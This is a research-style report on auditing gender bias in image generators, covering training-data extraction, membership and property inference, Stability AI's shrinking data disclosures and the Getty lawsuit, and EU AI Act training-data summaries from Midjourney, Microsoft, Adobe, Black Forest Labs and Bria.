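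The researchers used each developer's recommended settings, including a guidance scale of 3.5 for Flux and 7.0 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. For the Stable Diffusion models only, they also added "a high-quality picture of" to the start of the prompts, because it improved the images. A few extra words can change the images a great deal, as they did for FLUX.1-dev's portraits of surgeons.

Naik and Nushi's result for "person" has the same weakness. They asked DALL·E 2 for "a portrait of" a person and Stable Diffusion for "a photo of" one, because those phrases produced better pictures from each model. In the study of 62 occupations, Stable Diffusion's portraits tended to show more men than its other pictures. Some of the gap between the two models could therefore come from the difference in wording.

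Hammad and Sowah suggest that Emu produced more balanced results than Stability AI's models because Meta probably used more diverse data. They used Emu through WhatsApp, where the phone's country code seemed to affect the images. When they requested images of a politician using a Pakistani number, 86% contained a Pakistani flag. Images requested using a Ghanaian number showed a Ghanaian flag. Meta has not confirmed that it uses the country code, but the image generator was apparently receiving more than the words they typed, and these hidden additions could have affected gender as well.

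Meta also trained Emu in two stages, first on 1.1 billion image–text pairs and then on a few thousand pictures selected for their quality. A better balance could come from either dataset, the product around the model, or some combination of these.

Agreement between models is just as hard to interpret. Girrbach and colleagues ranked prompts by the share of women in each model's images and found very similar rankings across models, especially for activities and occupations. The models may have been trained on similar web pictures. They may also have similar text encoders, since developers often reuse existing ones. Comparing rankings also leaves out how many women each model generates overall.

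In this comparison, Girrbach and colleagues did not find that the larger models were clearly less biased, which counts against the idea that gender bias fades as models grow.

### Images that a model has memorised

Some researchers have tried to recover training images from a finished model. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) generated many pictures from the same prompt. These pictures normally differ because the starting noise is random, so if many are nearly identical, the model has probably memorised a training image.

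They began with the public training data for Stable Diffusion 1.4. They compared the images by their CLIP descriptions, picked out the 350,000 with the most near-copies in the dataset, and used the captions as prompts. For each caption they generated 500 images, or 175 million in total. They flagged a caption if at least 10 of its 500 images were nearly identical, then compared the flagged pictures with the originals. They measured the difference between two images a and b as:

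distance = √[Σ(a_i − b_i)² / d]

Here a_i and b_i are corresponding values in the two images, and d is the number of values. Carlini and colleagues counted a picture as a copy if the distance was 0.15 or less. They found 94 copies this way and 13 more by eye.

The researchers recovered 107 images, about one for every 3,300 captions they tried, and those captions were the most likely to work. Most of the recovered images had at least 100 near-copies in the training data. When the researchers tried 10,000 unusual images instead, they recovered none.

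The team recovered images at a higher rate from Google's Imagen, which was trained partly on unpublished data, getting 23 from the 1,000 most repeated captions. They attribute the higher rate to differences such as model size and training length, though choosing only the most repeated captions would also have raised it.

Roughly 62 of the memorised images recovered from Stable Diffusion, or about 58%, were photographs of a recognisable person. We could count the men and women in them, but we could infer almost nothing from that count about the other training images. Suppose women are 20% of the engineers in a training set, and the model is three times as likely to memorise a man's picture because websites repeat those pictures more often. Women would then be only about 8% of the recovered engineers. Many memorised photographs also seem to show celebrities, whose captions give a name but no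 occupation.

The method also depended on having the captions. When a system's training data is unpublished, outsiders have to guess which captions the developer used. They sometimes succeed with famous pictures. *GenAI Confessions* (2025) uses 74 images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 appears to have memorised and 10 that Midjourney v6 does, many of them of well-known people. Ten pictures can be good evidence that those particular images were in Midjourney's training data, but they can't be used to estimate how many of the engineers pictured in that data were women.

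*Finding DoRI* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and Struppek, 2026) still describes memorisation, the verbatim copying of training images, as a significant risk. But developers have good reasons to prevent it, and the better they succeed, the fewer training images auditors will recover.

### Testing whether a picture was in the training data

An auditor can use a membership test to find out whether the developer trained on a picture the auditor already has. A model should be better at removing noise from pictures it was trained on, so the auditor usually adds noise to the picture and measures the model's error in predicting that noise. If the error is below some threshold, the auditor concludes that the picture was in the training data.

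These tests can work very well on small models. Carlini and colleagues trained diffusion models on halves of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures of animals and vehicles. Their best-known test identified 71% of the training images while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. The test required training 16 models for comparison, which is impractical for a full-size generator.

Liang and You (2024), in *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models*, argue that earlier tests made these attacks look more effective than they are. Researchers had often tested small models trained on each image hundreds of times, whereas a large model may be trained on each image only once. Other tests used LAION pictures as the training images and pictures from another collection, MS-COCO, as the images outside the training set. A program can tell those collections apart by their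 style. Liang and You trained one without using Stable Diffusion, and it correctly identified 90% of the LAION pictures while mislabelling 12% of the MS-COCO pictures as training images.

They then repeated the tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with both groups of pictures drawn from LAION. Three tests based on the model's error, set to allow 1% false alarms, identified only 1.3% to 1.6% of the training images, barely more than the 1% expected from guessing. Two tests that used a trained classifier identified about 70% and 67%, but they also flagged 27% of the pictures the model was not trained on.

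False alarms on that scale would ruin a gender count. Suppose an auditor has 100,000 photographs of engineers from the web, and 1,000 of them were in the training data. A test that finds 70% of the training images and wrongly flags 27% of the others would select 700 training images and 26,730 others. Fewer than 3% of the selected pictures would be training images, so their gender balance would mostly reflect the auditor's own collection.

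A perfect test would be much more useful, but the auditor would still need a collection that included most of the pictures the developer might have used. Tests that measure the model's error also require its weights, which OpenAI and Midjourney do not release. Researchers are still working on these limits. *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (2026) concerns tests that treat the model as a closed box, and *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (2026) aims to do without the extra models and comparison pictures many tests need.

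### Inferring the gender balance of the training data

Property inference tries to estimate a proportion in the whole training set, such as the share of men, rather than anything about individual pictures. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey of safety research, credits Hu and Pang with the first comprehensive study of property inference for diffusion models.

In *PriSampler*, Hu and Pang (2023) trained 20 small models on celebrity faces. Men made up 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of each training set. They then generated faces, labelled them with a gender classifier and used the share of men among them as an estimate of the share in the training data. The estimates were off by zero to seven percentage points and changed little after about 500 images.

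This is the same calculation as in an ordinary audit, but the result is treated as a fact about the training data. It worked because few steps separated the training data from the generated images. The models had no captions, prompts or text encoders, and nobody had filtered the images by content or rewritten a request. Hu and Pang state their assumption that the generated images should resemble the training set because the model learned from it. An auditor of a commercial image generator would need to show that this resemblance holds.

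The second half of their paper demonstrates how easily the assumption can fail. Hu and Pang treated the real share of men as something a company might want to keep secret, and built a way to disguise it. They first taught a simple classifier to separate half-finished images that would become men from those that would become women. During sampling, their program then shifts each half-finished image x across the boundary:

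x′ = x + αh

Here h is the direction that separates men from women, and the sign of α decides which gender appears. By choosing the sign for each image, the model's owner can set the share of men to 50% or any other value. This changes neither the training data nor the network, so an auditor who applied the first half of the paper to these images would get the wrong answer.

An auditor might try to correct for such distortions by training many models on data with known shares of women, plotting the share each one draws, and using the curve to work out the share in another model's data. The auditor would need to know how the developer built that model, and the method would fail wherever the curve is flat. In the sample of Stable Diffusion's training images, women were a larger share of the technicians than of the engineers, but version 1.4 drew almost no women for either job. Someone who saw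 only those pictures could not have told which job had the larger share of women in the data, or whether either had more than a few. This problem would be common, because most occupations in the audit of 3,217 prompts produced almost only men.

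## Why developers stopped naming their data: Stability AI and others

Generated images don't reveal the make-up of the training data, so outsiders depend on what developers disclose. Stability AI named the source of its training images for the first two generations of Stable Diffusion. It described the data for later generations much more vaguely, although it still let anyone download the models.

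### From LAION-5B to "an internal dataset"

| Version | Date | Description of the training images |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1.4 | August 2022 | Named subsets of LAION-5B |
| 2.0 and 2.1 | November and December 2022 | A subset of LAION-5B, with filter settings |
| SDXL 1.0 | July 2023 | "an internal dataset" |
| 3 | March 2024 (paper) | "our large-scale image dataset" |
| 3.5 Large | October 2024 | "synthetic data and filtered publicly available data" |

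CompVis, a university research group, released the first generation of Stable Diffusion using computers that Stability AI provided. Stability AI released the second generation itself and was still specific about the data. Its model card for Stable Diffusion 2 says the model was trained from scratch on a subset of LAION-5B. The company had removed images that LAION's detector rated as likely to be pornographic, using a strict threshold of 0.1, and had kept only those with an aesthetic score of at least 4.5. The card for the next version, *stabilityai stable diffusion 2 1*, lists the dataset as "LAION-5B and subsets".

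A researcher with LAION's files could use these details to apply the same thresholds and check whether the filter removed more captions mentioning women than men, as OpenAI's filters did. Stable Diffusion 2's text encoder was also better documented than the first generation's. It came from OpenCLIP, which trains its models on public data, whereas the earlier encoder was trained on OpenAI's unpublished collection.

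With SDXL, Stability AI stopped naming its training data. In *SDXL*, Podell, English and colleagues (2023) describe training the model on "an internal dataset", and their account of the training doesn't name the source of the images. They do give the number of steps and the batch size, which imply that the first phase processed about 1.2 billion images, counting repeats. They also chart the heights and widths of the images, 39% of which were too small for the usual training method.

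The same paper criticises companies that keep their models closed, because this makes it hard "to assess the biases and limitations of these models". The criticism is fair, but finding the cause of a bias in SDXL requires the training data as well as the model.

*Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper on Stable Diffusion 3, names the public datasets used for its smaller experiments. For the full-size model, it describes the filters used to remove explicit images, images with low aesthetic scores and near-duplicates, but does not name the source of the data.

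The developers also had a program called CogVLM write new captions, and trained on an equal mix of these and the originals. Suppose a web page captions a photograph "engineer inspects bridge", and CogVLM describes it as "a man in a hard hat on a bridge". The new caption links the image to men and hard hats but not directly to engineers. Even a researcher who knew where the images came from would need the new captions to count how many men and women were labeled "engineer" in training.

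To test the new captions, the developers trained two models for 250,000 steps each, one with only the original captions and one with the mix. The mix raised the score on a test of how well images match prompts from 43.3% to 49.8%. The test covered things like colours, positions and counting, so it did not show whether captions cause gender imbalance. Someone with both models could still test for this by giving them gender-neutral prompts and comparing the results.

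Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large* (2024), a model card in the same online catalogue as the card for version 2.1, has one sentence under the heading "Training Data", and it names no dataset. The sentence mentions "publicly available" data, which could describe almost any picture on the open web, and "synthetic data", which could mean captions written by a program or pictures made by another image generator. Such pictures might pass on that generator's gender imbalance.

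The card also describes the model's images as "representative of the world, with different skin tones and features" but gives no figures to support this. In the audit of 3,217 everyday prompts, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large generated more men than women.

The European Open Source AI Index's *Stable Diffusion* entry, which covers version 3.5, lists the model as "originally trained on LAION-5B" but adds that the language about the data is not very clear. It cites LAION's 2022 paper for the training claim, but that paper came out two years before version 3.5, so it is not evidence that version 3.5 used LAION.

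### What the Getty case put on record

Getty Images, which licenses photographs to publishers and advertisers, sued Stability in the UK on 16 January 2023, between the releases of Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL. It accused the company of copying millions of Getty's pictures to train the models. The same month, artists including the illustrator Sarah Andersen sued Stability, Midjourney and the art site DeviantArt in California.

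The UK case went to trial in June 2025, and the High Court of Justice ruled in November in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025). Getty had by then dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, so the court never decided whether training on Getty's pictures was lawful. It dismissed the remaining copyright claim, reasoning that a model that does not store pictures is not an infringing copy of them. Getty won part of its trade mark claim because some versions of the model had generated images with its watermarks, but the judge called her findings "historic and extremely limited in scope".

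The judgment adds several facts that SDXL's developers had left out of their paper:

- Both sides accepted that every version in the case, including SDXL, had learned from subsets of LAION-5B. The "internal dataset" therefore came at least partly from a public list.
- Stability admitted that the English part of LAION-5B contains about 12.3 million of Getty's pictures and videos, or roughly 0.5% of the list.
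- In March 2023, Stability's staff discussed a test picture from an unfinished version of SDXL that had a Getty watermark. One suggested going back to an earlier checkpoint and continuing with "the Dewatermarked LAION".

The judge also noted that the model cards for SDXL "no longer record how these Models were trained", but she gave no reason for the change.

SDXL used LAION, but a gender count of LAION may not match the images SDXL was trained on, because Stability may have removed some of them. The staff messages mention removing Getty's pictures, and the removal seems to have worked. Getty's team tried 2,600 times to produce its watermarks with SDXL and a related model, 1.6, and got none, although separate tests later produced four. Getty sells many staged photographs of people at work, so if Stability removed a large share of them, the balance of men and women for some jobs could have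 changed in either direction.

Even a trial with compulsory document disclosure did not produce a full account of the data. The judge declined to estimate how many of Getty's pictures Stability had used, partly because she had no evidence of how well the filters worked. Stability's technical expert assumed that filtering had improved for SDXL but could not be sure, because the SDXL model card had no information about filtering.

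The disputes continue. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* describes Getty's plan to ask the Court of Appeal, at a hearing in November 2026, to find Stability liable for copyright infringement. Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says* reports that a photography company has also sued Stability, DeviantArt and the AI company Runway, accusing them of training on at least 100,000 of its pictures of cars.

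### Copyright liability

A public list of training images helps copyright owners find their work. Watermarks alone could have made Getty suspect that Stability had used its pictures, but LAION's list made it possible to count those pictures. A company that expects to be sued therefore has a clear motive to stop publishing such lists, and Stability's descriptions of its training data became vaguer within months of the first lawsuits.

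That timing suggests that the lawsuits caused the change, but does not prove it. In May 2023, four months after Getty sued, Stability AI still wrote in a statement to the US Congress, *Implications of AI for the Creative Process*, that Stable Diffusion was "trained on a subset of the open LAION-5B dataset". It also defended the training as fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission. However, Stability had already published the source of the older models' data, so repeating it revealed nothing new. Naming the data for a new model could have created a new legal risk.

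OpenAI was already vague about the training images for the public version of DALL·E 2 in 2022, before either lawsuit, so the Getty case cannot have caused that vagueness. Fear of future copyright claims could still have influenced it.

Copyright liability is therefore a motive that critics infer from circumstances. In public, Stability's position was that it had done nothing unlawful.

### Competition and trade secrets

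OpenAI openly cited competition and safety when it withheld details of GPT-4, a language model released in March 2023, including how it had built the dataset. During Getty Images' case against it, Stability AI asked the High Court to remove two short passages from the judgment, and the judge agreed that they contained information like a technical trade secret. She did not say whether they concerned training data. She had also found that both companies had marked too much of their evidence as confidential.

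Competition is a plausible reason for Stability to keep its training data secret. Stability gives away its models, so its choice of training images may be one of the few things a competitor can't copy. Anyone can download LAION's list of image links, but cleaning, selecting and captioning the images takes work and could make a model better.

Trade secrecy is a weaker explanation for why Stability didn't name its image sources, given what it did publish about Stable Diffusion 3. The company told competitors which program wrote the new captions, what proportion of them to use and how much they helped. The source of the images would probably be less useful to a rival than to a copyright owner, although a rival might also want to know about an unusual source or supplier.

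### Confidentiality terms in data purchases

A company that buys pictures may promise not to reveal the seller, the price or the contents of the collection. OpenAI says it uses licensed images and data from partners, so such promises could explain part of its silence. This explanation is mostly an inference, because the contracts are normally private and outsiders can't tell how often they forbid a developer to name its supplier.

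Some companies do announce their agreements. *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?* (Gould, 2026) describes a licensing deal that Getty made public in June 2026. The deal shows that an image library and an AI developer can name each other, although it concerns the display of Getty's pictures, and a contract for training data might have stricter terms.

Confidentiality terms also can't explain why a developer would withhold the names of free public sources. Stability, for example, downloaded the images on LAION's list without going through a seller.

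### Privacy and illegal content

Publishing a list of image links can expose the people in the pictures and direct others to illegal material. LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023 after researchers found images of child sexual abuse in it. A developer that had used the dataset might have worried about being associated with those images.

The Getty case offers some evidence of this worry. Stability decided not to call a former employee who had worked for LAION. In a letter to the court, its lawyers listed several reasons, including that Getty might question him about this material and that he might need his own legal advice before testifying. The letter shows that the subject had become legally sensitive, although the lawyers were explaining a witness's absence, not the wording of a model card.

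The discovery cannot explain why SDXL's developers did not name their data, because they published their paper five months earlier. It could have influenced the descriptions of Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5.

Secrecy also makes it harder to protect privacy and safety. Researchers could find the abuse images because LAION's list was public, and people could search it for pictures of themselves and ask LAION to remove the links. Stability told Congress that it would honour creators' requests to leave their work out of future models. Such requests are harder to make when creators can't find out whether a company has their work.

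Privacy is a better reason to withhold a dataset's links than to withhold its name or make-up. As a compromise, Girrbach and colleagues shared their gender labels for LAION-400M only with researchers who accept certain terms.

### The cost of documentation

Describing billions of pictures in detail is hard, and a company can lose track of what it used. Stability's head of data strategy told the High Court that he had limited knowledge of the datasets for models released before he joined in October 2023, including SDXL 1.0. His team had to investigate whether particular pictures had been used in training.

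But naming a source costs almost nothing, and Stability managed it in three words for version 2.1. Even a gender count does not require anyone to look at billions of pictures. To estimate the share of women among the people pictured in a job, with a margin of error m, a developer needs a random sample of about:

n = p(1 − p) × (1.96 / m)²

Here p is the true share of women, and the required sample, n, is largest when p is 50%. For a margin of five percentage points, n is about 385. A hundred jobs would take 38,500 pictures, which one person could label in just under three working weeks at ten seconds a picture. The labeller would have to check more than that, because some pictures would show nobody or a crowd and be discarded, but the work would still cost very little compared with training a model. Software could do most of the labelling, as it did for nearly 200 million people in LAION-400M.

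### The lack of reward for disclosure

A company that publishes its data sources takes on legal and commercial risks, while the benefits go mostly to researchers and the public. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled since 2023, provides some evidence of how companies respond. It scores companies on 100 indicators, each covering whether the company has disclosed enough about a particular subject.

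In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report that the average transparency score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Midjourney and xAI, the developer of Grok, tied for last with 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), neither company shared any information about the data used to build its models.

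The index covers much more than training data. In 2025, 20 of its indicators concerned data:

- 12 on how the company acquired it, such as the five largest public sources and the terms of any licences
- 3 on how the company processed it
- 5 on its properties: size, languages, subject areas, access for outsiders and whether others could replicate it

The other 80 cover matters such as computing power, risks and use. The share of women is not among the five data properties, so a company could score full marks on those without disclosing anything about gender. Most of the companies are known mainly for language models.

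The yearly averages are not directly comparable. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers changed the indicators in 2025 and made several harder to satisfy. They also scored four companies for the first time: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), Midjourney (14) and xAI (14). Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so including them lowered it by eight or nine points.

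Some of the decline probably comes from companies becoming less open. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven did worse, including Meta, which fell from 60 to 31. Some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously published. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. But a company can also score lower on a harder test without becoming more secretive, and the published averages do not separate the two effects.

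The index also can't confirm the change at Stability, which scored well above average in 2023 but was not among the 13 companies scored in 2025.

Wan, Klyman and colleagues suggest that the largest companies want to avoid very low scores but have little incentive to earn high ones. The companies did not give this reason themselves, but it fits the finding that companies selling mainly to other businesses score much higher, perhaps because business customers ask more questions about data. IBM scored 95, which shows that a large developer can disclose a great deal when it wants to. New disclosure laws in the EU and California may change the incentives.

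### Would these reasons justify withholding gender counts?

A developer could publish only the share of women among its training images for each of 100 jobs. Nobody could identify a photograph, a photographer or a supplier from a figure such as "18% of engineers are women", and a competitor would learn little from it. To protect privacy and contracts further, the developer could leave out any job with only a few pictures, or with nearly all its pictures from a single seller.

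Developers have already published this kind of summary for data they otherwise withhold, without releasing a list of links. Podell and colleagues charted the sizes of the images in SDXL's internal dataset. OpenAI reported in 2022 how much its filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" and "man" in DALL·E 2's captions, but did not name the websites the images came from.

Three percentages for each job would be especially useful: the share of women before filtering, the share after filtering, and the share among images whose captions do not state a gender. The first two would show whether filtering had lowered the share of women. The third would be a fairer comparison for images made from gender-neutral prompts. Researchers could then measure bias amplification without seeing the training images.

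There are reasonable arguments against publishing even these figures. A company that can find and count its pictures of nurses can probably also search for pictures from a particular agency, and a copyright owner might use the published count to argue in court that it should. The figures could also hurt the company's reputation while rivals that published nothing escaped criticism. A journalist might present 10% women among pictures of engineers as proof that the company caused the imbalance, when the pictures could simply reflect what was on the web.

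Counting the people in training images by gender also intrudes on their privacy, because someone has to assign them a perceived gender, sometimes wrongly, without their consent. A developer could reduce the harm by labelling only a sample and deleting the individual labels afterwards.

The objections to publishing a gender count are weaker than those to releasing a full list of images. The legal risk is indirect, and a company could answer misleading headlines by explaining how it counted. The lack of reward is harder to overcome because it applies to any voluntary disclosure. It may explain why a company doesn't publish a count, but it doesn't justify withholding one.

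A published count would also be hard to trust if outsiders could not check it. A developer could choose a flattering set of jobs, or count the images before applying a filter that removed many women. An independent auditor could repeat the count on a random sample, under a confidentiality agreement to keep the images private. IBM already gives auditors and other outside parties access to its training data, but Stanford HAI found no other company in the index that did.

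## What Midjourney and others disclosed under the new laws

The European Union's AI Act and California's AB 2013 now require developers to publicly describe their training data. Stanford CRFM's *Midjourney Transparency Report* gave Midjourney a score of zero for explaining how it acquires data. The company published its first summary under the EU law in March 2026.

### What the EU requires

The AI Act's rule applies to general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Several companies have filed summaries for their image generators under it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the rule also covers free, open-source models. A provider must publish the summary by the time it puts a model on the EU market. If it later trains the model on more data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner after a major change.

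The rule takes effect in stages:

- **2 August 2025:** providers of new models have to publish a summary.
- **2 August 2026:** the Commission's AI Office can enforce the rule, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.
- **2 August 2027:** summaries are due for models that were on the market before August 2025.

DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 are old enough to fall under the last deadline. Their providers may leave gaps where information is missing or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve, if they explain why.

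Providers have to use a form that the Commission published in July 2025. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) includes these fields:

- the number of images after processing, in one of three bands: under 1 million, 1 million to 1 billion, or over 1 billion
- the names of "large" public datasets, with links, and a general description of the others
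- whether the provider used licensed images or other private collections
- the names of any crawlers (programs that collect material from websites), the dates of collection and the main domains
- whether the provider trained on user data or on synthetic data, meaning the output of other AI models
- how the provider respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content

A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that the provider used. If a provider used public datasets with 2 billion images in total, it would have to name each one that supplied more than 60 million. For crawled websites, the provider has to list the top 10% of domains by amount of content, in the form "example.com". Small and medium-sized companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

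No field requires providers to report the proportions of demographic groups among the people shown. The Commission states in its notice that providers don't have to disclose the "exact mix and composition" of their sources. Providers can comment on demographic characteristics in two fields, one for the whole training set and one for crawled material. They can keep the first answer general and limit it to information that is relevant and readily available.

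The Commission also hopes the summaries will help companies that build on a model to assess the diversity of its data and prevent discrimination. To do that for gender, the companies would need at least a rough count by gender.

The form also does not cover several steps that can change a model's gender balance. Providers do not have to report AI-written captions as synthetic data. The field on illegal content excludes ordinary data selection, so a provider need not describe its aesthetic filter there. The field for model dependencies is for general-purpose models that the provider modified, so a developer that reuses another company's text encoder unchanged may not have to name it.

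### Midjourney's answers

Midjourney (2026) dated its summary 17 March and used it for a family of image and video models, including versions 8, 8.1 and 8.2. It ticked the box for more than 1 billion images, a category that would include a dataset the size of LAION-5B or one ten times larger.

Midjourney also ticked "yes" for public datasets of text and images. In the space for the names of the large ones, it wrote that its data includes "a wide variety of data publicly accessible online". Under the 3% rule, a developer that used public image datasets must have at least one large one unless it used 34 or more, since 33 datasets of 3% each would make up only 99%. Midjourney may have used that many, but it doesn't claim to have. Readers can't tell from this answer whether LAION-5B was one of its sources.

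Midjourney listed the main domains it had crawled as ".com, .org, and .net as well as other global sites". Millions of unrelated websites share these endings. A list of actual domains could have been informative, because a few sites often supply a large share of web images, as they did for LAION.

Midjourney didn't name its crawlers either, citing confidentiality obligations. Website owners therefore don't have the name they would need to block a particular crawler.

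The figure for text is hard to reconcile with the figure for images. Midjourney ticked "less than 1 billion tokens", where a token is a word or part of a word, and described the text as annotations and image captions. That averages less than one token per image, because the dataset has more than 1 billion images. Even five-word captions for every image would have pushed the total into the next band. Midjourney may have left most captions out of the count, trained on many images without captions, or ticked the wrong box.

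According to its summary, Midjourney removes low-quality images, filters the rest for safety, and trains on its users' prompts and on data about which images people prefer. In the cases described earlier, quality and safety filters had opposite effects on the share of women, so Midjourney's filters could have shifted the gender balance of its training data in either direction. The company gives no figures from before or after filtering.

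### Five summaries compared

Black Forest Labs' *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers FLUX 3, and Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2.6 / 2.6-Flash* (2026) covers two versions of its image generator. Adobe's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers Firefly Image Model 5, and Bria's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers FIBO, a model trained on licensed images.

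| | Midjourney | FLUX 3 | MAI-Image-2.6 | Firefly Image Model 5 | FIBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Images** | Over 1 billion | Over 1 billion | Over 1 billion | Over 1 billion | 479 million |
| **Text (tokens)** | Under 1 billion | 1 billion to 10 trillion | 1 billion to 10 trillion | Not listed | Up to 120 billion |
| **Large public datasets** | None named | "N/a" | Wikipedia | OpenImages v7 | None used |
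| **Licensed images** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | All |
| **Other private images** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Websites** | ".com, .org, and .net" | No crawlers used | Types of site | Flickr.com | None |
| **User data** | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Synthetic images** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Text encoder** | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named | SmolLM3-3B |
| **Gender of people shown** | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "Diverse", no figures |

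Black Forest Labs said it had used public image datasets but wrote "N/a" in the space for large ones. A dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, so taken literally, the answer means the company used at least 34. The company also trained FLUX 3 partly on pictures made by its earlier models, FLUX.1 and FLUX.2, which may have passed on their own gender imbalances.

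Microsoft gave more detail about its crawling. It named its crawler, Bingbot, and said it collected the data from February 2024 to May 2026. But it described the top 10% of domains only as a mixture of image hosts, blogs, social platforms, shops and regional sites. It added that a handful of large platforms and hosts, which it did not name, supplied a disproportionate share.

Microsoft also reports that its text data is in English, although many of the images came from sites with Japanese, German, Russian and other national domains. Microsoft mentions "extensive recaptioning", so new English captions, like those written for Stable Diffusion 3, probably replaced much of the original alternative text.

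Adobe searched photo-hosting, educational and museum sites for public-domain images without using crawlers, and named Flickr as the most relevant site. Its summary doesn't list text among the training data, so it gives no information about captions. The summary also lists Firefly Image Model 5 as a source of synthetic images for that model's own training, presumably meaning an earlier stage of the model.

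Bria was the only one of the five to give an exact number of images and to name its text encoder, which it says it disclosed voluntarily. It published this first summary on 2 August 2026, the day enforcement began and about nine months after FIBO reached the EU market.

### The share of women among the engineers

None of these five documents gives the share of women among the training images captioned "engineer", the total number of those images, or the overall share of women in the training data.

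Microsoft writes that it paid special attention to images of people, including portraits and full-body shots. It must have had some way of finding these images, but it does not report how many showed men or women. Microsoft and Adobe both entered "N/A" in the field for other characteristics of the data, where they could have described the people shown.

Only Bria mentions gender. It writes that its licensing agreements ensure "diverse representation across cultures, ethnicities, ages, genders and geographical locations". This is compatible with almost any share of women among engineers. A dataset could contain equal numbers of men and women overall, with women making up 5% of the engineers and 95% of the nurses. Bria also mentions "balanced coverage", but that refers to subject categories.

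Bria could probably answer the question itself. It records where each image came from, and all of its captions are machine-made. It could search the captions for "engineer" and label the few hundred pictures needed for a reliable estimate, although some captions may describe an engineer without naming the job.

Bria's figures would also help explain Getty Images' image generator, for which Getty Images (2026) lists FIBO Lite, a version of the same model, as the basis.

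### What researchers can do with the fuller summaries

A researcher can download OpenImages v7 and count the men and women in its pictures of engineers, or do the same with the images on Wikipedia. The result would describe one source, and neither Adobe nor Microsoft discloses how much of its training data came from that source. Suppose a fraction s of the images captioned "engineer" came from the named dataset, and women were a share k of those. Then the share of women among all the engineers is:

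W = sk + (1 − s)u

Here u is the share of women among the engineers from every other source. Since u could be anything from 0 to 1, W could be anything from sk to sk + (1 − s).

If a named dataset supplied 3% of the training images of engineers, and 30% of those showed women, the share of women across all the engineer images could be anywhere from 0.9% to 97.9%. If it supplied 90% of them, the range would narrow to between 27% and 37%. Counting the women in a named dataset therefore tells a researcher little unless the dataset is known to have supplied most of the relevant images. The 3% rule doesn't establish this, because it compares a dataset only with other public datasets, and licensed or crawled images could far outnumber all of them.

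Bria's summaries offer a better opportunity. The company filed a second one for an older model, Bria 3.2, which it also trained on 479 million licensed images collected up to June 2025. These appear to be the same images, but the captions and text encoders differ:

| | Bria 3.2 | FIBO |
|---|---|---|
| **Images** | 479 million | 479 million |
| **Caption text** | Up to 19.2 billion tokens | Up to 120 billion tokens |
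| **Average per image** | Up to 40 tokens | Up to 250 tokens |
| **Text encoder** | Google's T5 | Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B |

A researcher could give both models the prompt "a photo of an engineer". If women made up 10% of one model's engineers and 40% of the other's, the choice of training images could not explain the difference, provided that Bria used the same set for both. The cause would have to be the captions, the text encoder, the network or some other part of training or sampling. If the share were 10% for both, the images might be the main cause, but the two models could also have learned similar biases from their encoders.

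Researchers can inspect some of the encoders' own training data. Bria explains that Google trained T5 on C4, a text collection derived from Common Crawl, and refers readers to Hugging Face's public summary for SmolLM3-3B. Researchers could count how often "engineer" appears near words such as "he" and "she" in C4. This would test whether the gender association was present in T5's training text, but it would not show how strongly the encoder affects the pictures.

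FIBO is therefore useful for studying causes, even though nobody outside Bria can count its images. Researchers don't know which datasets Midjourney used, how it captioned the images or which text encoder it chose.

### How a Dublin lab graded the summaries

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin grades public summaries for transparency and usefulness. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, describe the method. They divided the form into eight sections and wrote 242 checks, such as whether the provider had given both a name and contact details. An evaluator awards each check 1 point, half a point or none, and important checks carry more weight. Expressed as a percentage, the basic calculation is:

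score = 100 × Σ(weight × points) / Σ(weight)

If a section has two checks, weighted 3 and 1, a summary that gets half marks on the first and full marks on the second scores 100 × (1.5 + 1) / 4 = 62.5%.

Transparency covers clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. Usefulness covers accessibility and how easy the information is to understand. In the published study, one person scored each summary and a second checked the scores. They recorded no disagreements, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than if both had scored the summaries independently.

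AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists the current grades, including these for image generators:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIBO | Bria | B+ | A+ |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria | B+ | A+ |
| Firefly | Adobe | C+ | B+ |
| FLUX.3 | Black Forest Labs | B | C |
| MAI-Image-2.6 | Microsoft | C+ | C |
| MAI-Image-2.5 | Microsoft | C+ | D+ |
| MAI-Image-2 | Microsoft | C+ | D+ |
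| GPT Images 2.0 | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Muse Image | Meta | C | D+ |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | ByteDance | C | D |
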